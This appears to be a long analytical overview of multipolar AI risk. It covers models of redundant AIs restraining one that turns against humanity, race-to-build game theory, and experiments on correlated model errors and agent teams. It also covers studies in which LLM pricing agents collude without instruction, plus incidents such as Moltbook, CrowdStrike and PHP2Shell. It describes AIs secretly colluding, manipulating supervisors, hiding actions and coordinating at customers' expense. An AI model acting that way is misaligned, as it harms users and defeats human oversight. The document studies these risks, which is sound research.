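| Number of AIs | Only the best of the others counts; each has a 5% chance of turning | Only the best of the others counts; the chance rises with capability, from 0 to 10% | The others' capabilities add up; each has a 5% chance of turning |
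|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 8.3% | 0.2% |

Real cooperation presumably falls between these extremes. The blog post represents this with a collaboration cost, which reduces each AI's contribution as the team grows. At a middling value, four equal AIs working together are only twice as strong as one. The model also covers the case where escape is easier than capture, which seems likely because an AI that wants to escape can hide its intentions until a good moment.

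The author then ran simulations with guesses for all these quantities. While the AIs were still fairly close in capability, the risk was, with 95% confidence, no more than 15% with ten AIs and no more than 1% with 200. But if each improvement multiplies an AI's capability instead of adding a fixed amount, the strongest AIs move further ahead of the typical one over time. After a long period of such growth, a risk above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 AIs. The author would use redundancy in the early days of superhuman AI and expects it to become less effective afterwards, perhaps quickly. This supports AI Impacts' argument that a leader could pull decisively ahead even in a slow takeoff.

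A reader commenting on *Redundant AI alignment*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the chance of turning might rise with capability because a cleverer AI can find more ways to manipulate any people supervising it. The author replied that the model is meant for a later stage, when alignment is largely solved and the AIs are too advanced for people to supervise well.

The favourable result also depends on the other AIs taking humanity's side. In the model, a second AI that has turned against humanity still counts towards stopping the first. The paper mentions that several deviant AIs might secretly collude but leaves this out of its calculations. If they did, their combined capabilities would help them against people, and the right-hand column of the table would no longer hold. The model can therefore show how useful cooperation would be if Drexler's safeguards against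 collusion worked, but not whether they would work.

### A race to build the first AI

These calculations assume that the AIs already exist. The number of developers may also matter while the AIs are being built, because each developer has a reason to take risks to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced what became the standard model of this problem.

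In one model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working properly and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

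A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are five teams, e is 1 and µ is 2, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, they all choose a safety level of 0.4. If one team lowered its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point. Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than a rival's win, so this would raise its expected payoff by 0.2 points. But the team already wins a fifth of the time, and the extra risk in those cases would lower its expected payoff by 0.2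 points. The two effects cancel out, so no team has a reason to change, and everyone faces a 60% risk of disaster.

With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety in this case is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce it. A larger µ raises it, because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team can gain by neglecting safety. When µ is 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

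| Enmity and number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, two teams | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, five teams | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak may try to compensate by taking risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind. Its safety level is then its lead divided by its enmity, so with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%.

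Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. For some low values of µ and enmity, the risk is also lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

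The finding about information looks less secure than the one about enmity. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins, whereas in the earlier model the highest score always wins. In the newer model, public information leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut back on safety if they learn that they are close. The second effect is larger only when a small lead almost decides the race. Otherwise, it is safer for all rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

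The main assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that the race ends with the first AI and only the winner's precautions matter. The model has no later stage in which other AIs could restrain a dangerous one. Its finding that having many teams can increase the danger therefore doesn't contradict the redundancy model, in which having many AIs can help. Having many developers could quite possibly make the first powerful AI more dangerous and later ones easier to contain.

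### How much the number of laboratories matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

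In this model, limiting computing power doesn't always reduce the danger. When there are only a few firms, giving each more resources can make the race safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A government that restricted chips without considering the number of competitors could therefore increase the risk. UChicago Harris also reports that a publicly funded project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful.

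In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how large the effect of competition might be. In the model, research makes AI more capable and more dangerous, while safety knowledge builds up over time. A laboratory that slows down by itself removes only its own part of the danger and may lose customers to its rivals. Each laboratory therefore goes faster than it would if they could all slow down together.

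| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 15 months | 81% |
| One common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| One common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. The 75% came from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other values to match it. The differences between the rows are more informative. Gan assumes that the number of laboratories doesn't change the total danger at any given pace, so the increase from 53% to 81% comes entirely from the laboratories' incentives. In the cases Gan calculated, the risk also rises if each additional laboratory adds its own danger.

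Under the common rule in the last row, laboratories would devote just 0.06% of their computing power to making AI more capable, which is close to a complete halt. Nearly all the benefit depends on the assumption that people keep learning about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would expose them to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

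Gan's model also offers an unexpected argument for openness. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, so part of the race would remain. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't account for how publication would help criminals and foreign rivals.

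Shared flaws, like those in the first example, can also make a race worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing an AI early and testing it first. In the model, a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike in their risks. Releasing early wins customers from a rival only if the rival's product would also have been safe to sell, which is more likely when the two products tend to be safe or unsafe together. Similar systems could therefore reach the public with less testing, as well as fail at the same time. A partial exception is that when tests are unreliable, a firm may prefer to wait and learn from what happens to its rival.

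In most of these models, each developer chooses its pace only once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, so they may be able to restrain themselves without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing can't last, and a firm that gets ahead eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

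In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder if firms can hide their newest systems for a while. Cheating becomes more profitable, because one firm could build up a large lead before the other noticed. Armstrong and colleagues drew the opposite lesson about information, because in their model ignorance stops teams from finding out how close the race is. Both effects are believable, but laboratories already know a good deal about one another from public tests, so it probably matters more in practice whether they can also see what their rivals haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that seeing unreleased systems would help.

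### When rival states would accept a moratorium

Countries could have the same problem as companies. Campaigners have proposed an international moratorium on superintelligence, and a common objection is that no state would keep to one, since each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models this as a game between two states. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

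Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose C. A winner that paused never loses control, but one that raced does 15% of the time, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. But racing makes a state more likely to win. If the states are equally capable and the outcome is fairly predictable, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

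With W at its maximum of 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing, the average payoffs to one state are as follows:

| What the states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would be better off if they paused. When C is 3, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause, but neither wants to pause alone, so whether both pause or both race depends on whether they trust each other. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races, because making the race a little more reckless would harm it more than falling behind would.

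A mutual pause becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.6, and pausing becomes the best choice in all circumstances above about 8.9. If the winner's advantage, W, falls to 0.7, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to help a side win. A network that kept the winner from dominating everyone else would lower W, which could make a pause easier to sustain. A state that expected the first superintelligence to give it control of the world would have more reason to cheat.

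In this model, two equally matched states can keep a mutual pause more easily than a strong state and a weak one. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the weaker state would race because it would otherwise have a poor chance of winning. It would join the pause only if C rose above about 3.6.

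Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger, while accepting that competition still dominates. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or to 3. The game also assumes that both states want to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. If so, an American attempt to get there first could start a race with China.

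The model's most important assumption is that when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence safely and receives the full prize. This is why a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each. A lasting ban would give neither state the prize, so its value would depend on how satisfied they were with the status quo. If they valued the status quo at only 0.2, and nothing else changed, a mutual pause would be stable only when C was above about 4. The model therefore supports a pause that leads to safe superintelligence more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

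## Experiments with groups of AI systems

The calculation with ten AIs depended on an invented figure for the share of the danger that comes from flaws they have in common. Nobody can measure that share directly, but researchers can measure how often today's models make the same ordinary mistakes. They can also put AI agents into teams and markets to see whether the agents correct each other or collude.

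### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models err independently by measuring how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, where 349 models had answered about 12,000 questions, the two models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

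As expected, models from the same company agreed more often. But accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, competing laboratories' models will fail in increasingly similar ways as they improve.

Shared errors matter most when one AI checks another, because a checker that makes the same error as the model it checks will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A labour department could reduce this problem, but probably not remove it, by buying its auditing AI from a competitor of the hiring software's maker.

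The strongest models of 2026 also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges pick the better of two answers, a task developers often give to AI when they train new models. The judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from three competing companies, and each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs of answers. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

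Hossain and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 therefore provide about as much as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is about 1.8 here. That limit would also apply to fifty such critics, the number in the earlier example of Drexler's safeguards. The formula describes how much information the judges provide, not how often their majority is right.

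In this experiment, the top models' errors were about as correlated across companies as among three versions of Google's Gemini, so choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Mixing strong judges with much weaker ones added more independent information, because the two groups tended to be wrong about different things. However, the weaker judges were wrong far more often, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models alone.

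Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk of the worst case, in which every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Models with independent errors would almost never all fail on the same problem, even if each got half the problems wrong. A standard statistical estimate based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small number of problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

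The format of the questions mattered a great deal. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, there were ten that no model got right. With options listed, at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right answer. Real problems rarely come with a list of answers, so multiple-choice tests probably make a network look safer than it is.

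Some apparent failures come from errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all of its 37 models got wrong, and found that some had faulty official answers. But faulty answers don't explain all the failures. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors on each question had a correlation between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the method. Removing the questions with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%.

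People's mistakes are also correlated, but apparently less strongly than those of AIs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A network that replaced its human members with AIs would therefore lose some of the diversity that makes it useful, even if the AIs were individually better forecasters.

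Combining models still helps in some cases. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

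This distinction matters for Drexler's safeguards. If a critic can prove that a plan is dangerous, for example by pointing to a line of code that anyone can test, one good critic is enough, so the 98.4% figure applies. If people can't check the objection themselves, they have to rely on how many AIs agree, and shared errors do much more damage.

All these experiments measure errors of knowledge and reasoning. They don't show whether models from different companies would share a harmful goal. Similar training could well produce similar goals, but the correlations above can't simply be used as the missing figure in the calculation with ten AIs.

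### Debate inside a single model

A single model might supply some of the missing diversity itself. Evans and colleagues base part of their case for social intelligence on a January 2026 study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The study found that this reasoning contains what it calls a "society of thought", in which different perspectives question each other, check claims and settle disagreements. The models reasoned better when the researchers strengthened this kind of conversation. Simpler models also began to reason more conversationally when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

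This is decent evidence that argument improves a model's reasoning, but not that the model is safe. All the voices come from one set of trained parameters, so they can share a blind spot or a harmful goal. In one of Chen's tests, repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among different models of similar quality.

The debate also serves whatever goal the model already has. Training that rewards correct answers encourages the voices to find mistakes in a calculation, but not to question whether the task should be done, so a misaligned model that argued with itself would probably just make better plans.

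### Do teams catch errors or spread them?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Teams and single agents were allowed the same total amount of reasoning, so each member of a team could do less.

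| Arrangement | How agents check the work | Tasks completed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agent checks it | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent team | They don't; a program joins their results together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Team of equals | They debate until they agree | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinated team | A lead agent divides the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid team | A lead agent checks, and members also talk to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |

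The error factor estimates, from the records of each run, how much extra work the agents' failures caused, not how many more wrong answers they gave. Independent teams had an error factor of seventeen, but they failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks against 53%). Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, the error factor had no clear effect of its own on success.

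The results also don't show that central control is safer than a network. Having somebody check the work seems to be what matters. The independent team was hardly a network, since its members never saw each other's work and nobody compared their answers. The team of equals, which is closer to what supporters of a network have in mind, completed slightly more tasks than the team with a leader.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or studied operations, and a coordinated team scored 81% higher than a single agent. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe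 and check the supplies, though neither job needed its own agent.

The best-supported result is that teams help less as individual agents improve. Once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents tended to lower the score. This is a problem for Drexler's claim that designers have a reason to use many systems even apart from safety. Companies can give a team a bigger budget than a single agent, but they would be paying extra to have agents check one another.

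In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building teams of agents that each have narrow skills and limited permissions, accepting some loss of ability for the sake of safety. For example, no single office assistant should be able to read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders. But they acknowledge that the agents need a coordinator. If the coordinator needs broad abilities and access to everything, the design recreates the single powerful AI it was meant to replace.

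In the team experiments, every agent was trying to do the task, so the results are about accidents. A team that catches honest mistakes may not catch an agent that hides what it is doing.

### Do AIs collude without being asked?

Economists tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), where two GPT-4 agents each set the price of a competing firm's product for 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next decision. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being an AI. The agents couldn't send each other messages.

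The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. One version only repeated that profit was the priority, and the firms given it together earned nearly as much as a monopoly would have. The other mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and found that prices were still above the competitive level after two years of progress in AI. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in a competitive market and 1.92 under a monopoly.

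The researchers also tested why prices stayed high. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It set a substantially higher price. Apparently, the agents kept prices up partly because they expected a price cut to provoke the other side.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cautions that high prices don't prove a cartel exists. Firms in a cartel keep prices high because they expect the others to punish them for undercutting, but agents might also charge too much because they misunderstand the market. Although customers pay the same either way, the difference matters for the wider debate because agents that punish defectors, unlike confused ones, could hold a conspiracy together.

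*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes high prices collapse. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Patient agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and impatient ones over a short period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
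| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

These results fit Drexler's account fairly well. He expected collusion to be harder with more actors, different aims and less shared information, and all three eventually lowered prices here. But the exception at three sellers is a reason not to assume that each extra AI makes a network safer. The last row is also a reason for caution, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed, which kept prices almost as high as between equals. Unequal AIs may therefore coordinate more easily than their variety suggests.

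The way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most ordinary pricing programs in that market end up charging little more than their costs. Language models that saw their competitor's past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

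Agents also find other ways to avoid competing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they divided the market by specialising in different products, a small-scale version of the bargain in Critch's story about three organisations that share out the planet. When the agents in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) could exchange messages, they coordinated their prices without being told to cooperate, and in one experiment they agreed to fix prices from the start. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a model rewrote the agents' instructions after each simulation, and the collusion became more stable. A company trying to raise profits could do this without intending to break the law.

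*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment by Syrnikov and colleagues in which an institution had to enforce rules strictly to curb collusion. This supports the case for a governed network over an ungoverned one.

However, the agents in the pricing experiments were mostly doing what their owners wanted, which was to make money, at their customers' expense. By contrast, an AI critic in Drexler's proposal that kept quiet about a dangerous plan would be betraying the people it worked for. The pricing experiments show that AIs can coordinate without plotting or even talking to each other, but not that they would do so against their own users.

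### Shared resources and fair markets

Coordination isn't always harmful. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues built in 2024, includes a lake with 100 tons of fish and five agents that live by fishing. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. The agents could therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the models overfished and destroyed the stock. Across the fishery and two similar problems, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of its runs.

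Those models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The agents also managed the resource better when they could talk to each other, and this finding may be more likely to hold for newer models. In the pricing experiments, however, agents used the chance to talk to overcharge their customers. Drexler's advice to restrict communication between AIs might therefore prevent some conspiracies but also make AIs worse at managing shared resources.

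Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, from 2025, tested something closer to the exchange that Peterson and her co-authors rely on. Some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others made offers on behalf of businesses. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Although everyone in such a market trades voluntarily, the fastest businesses gain the most. Once AIs do the shopping, the argument that civilisation serves its members will hold only if they compare offers at least as carefully as people do.

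### From small experiments to far stronger systems

Small experiments are better at showing that something can happen than that it can't. If two agents reach high prices without exchanging any messages, that shows collusion doesn't require secret communication. But if five agents fail to reach high prices, five stronger ones might still succeed, and so might the same five if they played for longer.

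The settings are also narrow. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* notes that economic experiments often have only two agents and fixed rules for how they interact. Agents outside these experiments could look for new partners, change the rules or switch to a different business. A percentage from one of these experiments is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in an economy with billions of agents.

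The trends across models are probably more useful than the percentages. More accurate models share more errors, and better agents gain less from working in teams. Both trends count against the hope that a network will automatically become safer as its members improve. But researchers found these trends in models of roughly human ability or below, and the trends could weaken or reverse in much more capable systems.

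The biggest gap in these experiments is that none tested whether a group of AIs could restrain a much stronger member, which was the decisive question in the redundancy model. In all of them, the researchers could stop the run at any time, and no agent could disable another or take over its computers. The closest test was the experiment by Keppo and colleagues with two unequal sellers, in which the weaker AI followed the stronger one's lead.

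## What has been observed in AI systems already in use

Researchers could end those experiments at any time, but nobody has that power over software that thousands of companies and households run. Failures in real use are therefore a useful check on the laboratory results. But none of the systems below could have taken over the world, so their failures are much better evidence about accidents and misuse than about takeover.

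### A social network for AI agents

OpenClaw is a free program that keeps an AI agent running on its owner's computer, where it can read messages and carry out tasks without waiting for a prompt. On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site only for such agents. Schlicht said that his agent had built the site and that no person had written any of the code. Within 72 hours Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

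According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled all these agents, an average of 88 each. The site set no limit on registrations, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Riegler and Gautam, of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, collected 19,802 posts from the first three days but only 2,812 comments. Their collection may be incomplete, but it suggests that most registered agents never posted and that those that did seldom got a reply.

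Some agents wrote about their own consciousness, and some founded a mock religion with a lobster theme. It is hard to tell how much of this was the agents' own idea. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an owner who wants an agent to join gives it instructions to download a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry out the steps in it. The agent looks at the latest posts and may comment on one or write its own. A person verifies each agent by email and with a post on X, but owners can still tell their agents what to write. The paper hypothesizes that agents do whatever is in the file and ignore what they find only in reference documents. If so, they returned every half-hour because of a timer rather than a desire to socialize.

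*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for people who favour a network. It uses a public archive that records activity on the site without taking part. Agents passed each other risky instructions, but other agents objected to some of these posts, though no human moderator had asked them to. This suggests that agents will sometimes check one another without an institution making them. However, a warning in the comments doesn't help an agent that has already followed the instructions. The objections may also just reflect the safety training of the few models that most of the agents ran on, in which case they were not very independent.

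The security failures were mostly familiar. Wiz discovered that Moltbook's operators had carelessly left its database open to anyone, exposing about 35,000 email addresses and the keys that would let a stranger post as any agent on the site. Another company, Koi Security, checked 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public library and found 341 malicious ones planted by criminals.

The file on Moltbook's server was potentially more dangerous, because anyone who took control of it could have sent new orders to every participating agent within half an hour. Moltbook was decentralised by Buterin's first two tests, since it ran on many computers with thousands of owners, but all the agents took instructions from one place. Evans and colleagues call OpenClaw and Moltbook "embryonic glimpses" of a future in which intelligence is plural and social, which is a guess about where such sites may lead. In the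 first weeks, people observed a large number of programs working through the same to-do list.

### One faulty file

A shared source of instructions has already caused a worldwide failure, though no AI agents were involved. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent one that required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm for months because earlier files had let the program skip the last piece. This time Falcon tried to read the missing piece from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. Because Falcon starts early whenever the computer does, many machines crashed again each time someone restarted them.

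CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Machines that had crashed often couldn't receive the corrected file, so staff had to delete the faulty file from each machine by hand.

These computers belonged to many independent organisations, but that did not protect them from a common-cause failure. Ten AIs with a shared flaw are little safer than one for the same reason. Different software did help, since computers running macOS or Linux kept working. Sending the file to a few customers first would also have helped, and CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages. AI companies face much the same choice, because when a company changes a model on its own servers, every customer can get the new version at once.

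### Many programs, one collapse

The trading programs in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 had different owners and different designs, and they mostly did what their owners had told them to do. US regulators investigated for months and described the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the US stock market. It aimed to account for 9% of all trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.
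2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They didn't want to hold them for long, so they soon began selling them to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
3. The fund's program treated this activity as a sign of a busy market and sold faster.
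4. Other firms' programs noticed the unusual prices and stopped trading, as a precaution. Buyers became so scarce that a few shares in large companies sold for one cent.
5. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered.

At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. American prosecutors later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders about demand by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

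Most of these programs had rules that were sensible individually. A firm is prudent to stop trading when prices look wrong, but if every firm does so at once, the fall gets worse. Critch's "flash war" is similar because each side's defences add to the danger. The crash continued despite the programs' many owners until a simple rule that applied to all of them stopped it. This is good evidence for the circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues want in markets for AI agents. The comparison is limited, however, because all trading in those contracts went through one exchange, which could stop it, and the exchanges could cancel many of the most absurd share sales afterwards. Agents that work across hundreds of websites have no central exchange that can stop them, and some of their actions can't be cancelled.

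### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, more than a decade old and together called PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024 but could find no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem since then.

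In August 2026 the security company Calif audited PHP's code with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found the first flaw. OpenAI paid for the audit, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web). A few weeks later a team at Google-owned Wiz found the flaws independently, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how maintainers, researchers and security companies then coordinated for two months. They planned to protect the biggest web hosts first and publish the fixes on 21 October.

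News of the problem got out early. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, for TechTarget, that many people feared attackers with AI would act before repairs were made, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The European Union's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Whittaker still thinks the embargo largely held, presumably because the public learned that something was wrong but not how to exploit it.

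At least one attacker may have known about the flaws before they were made public. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to use them on 17 October, four days before publication. The attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

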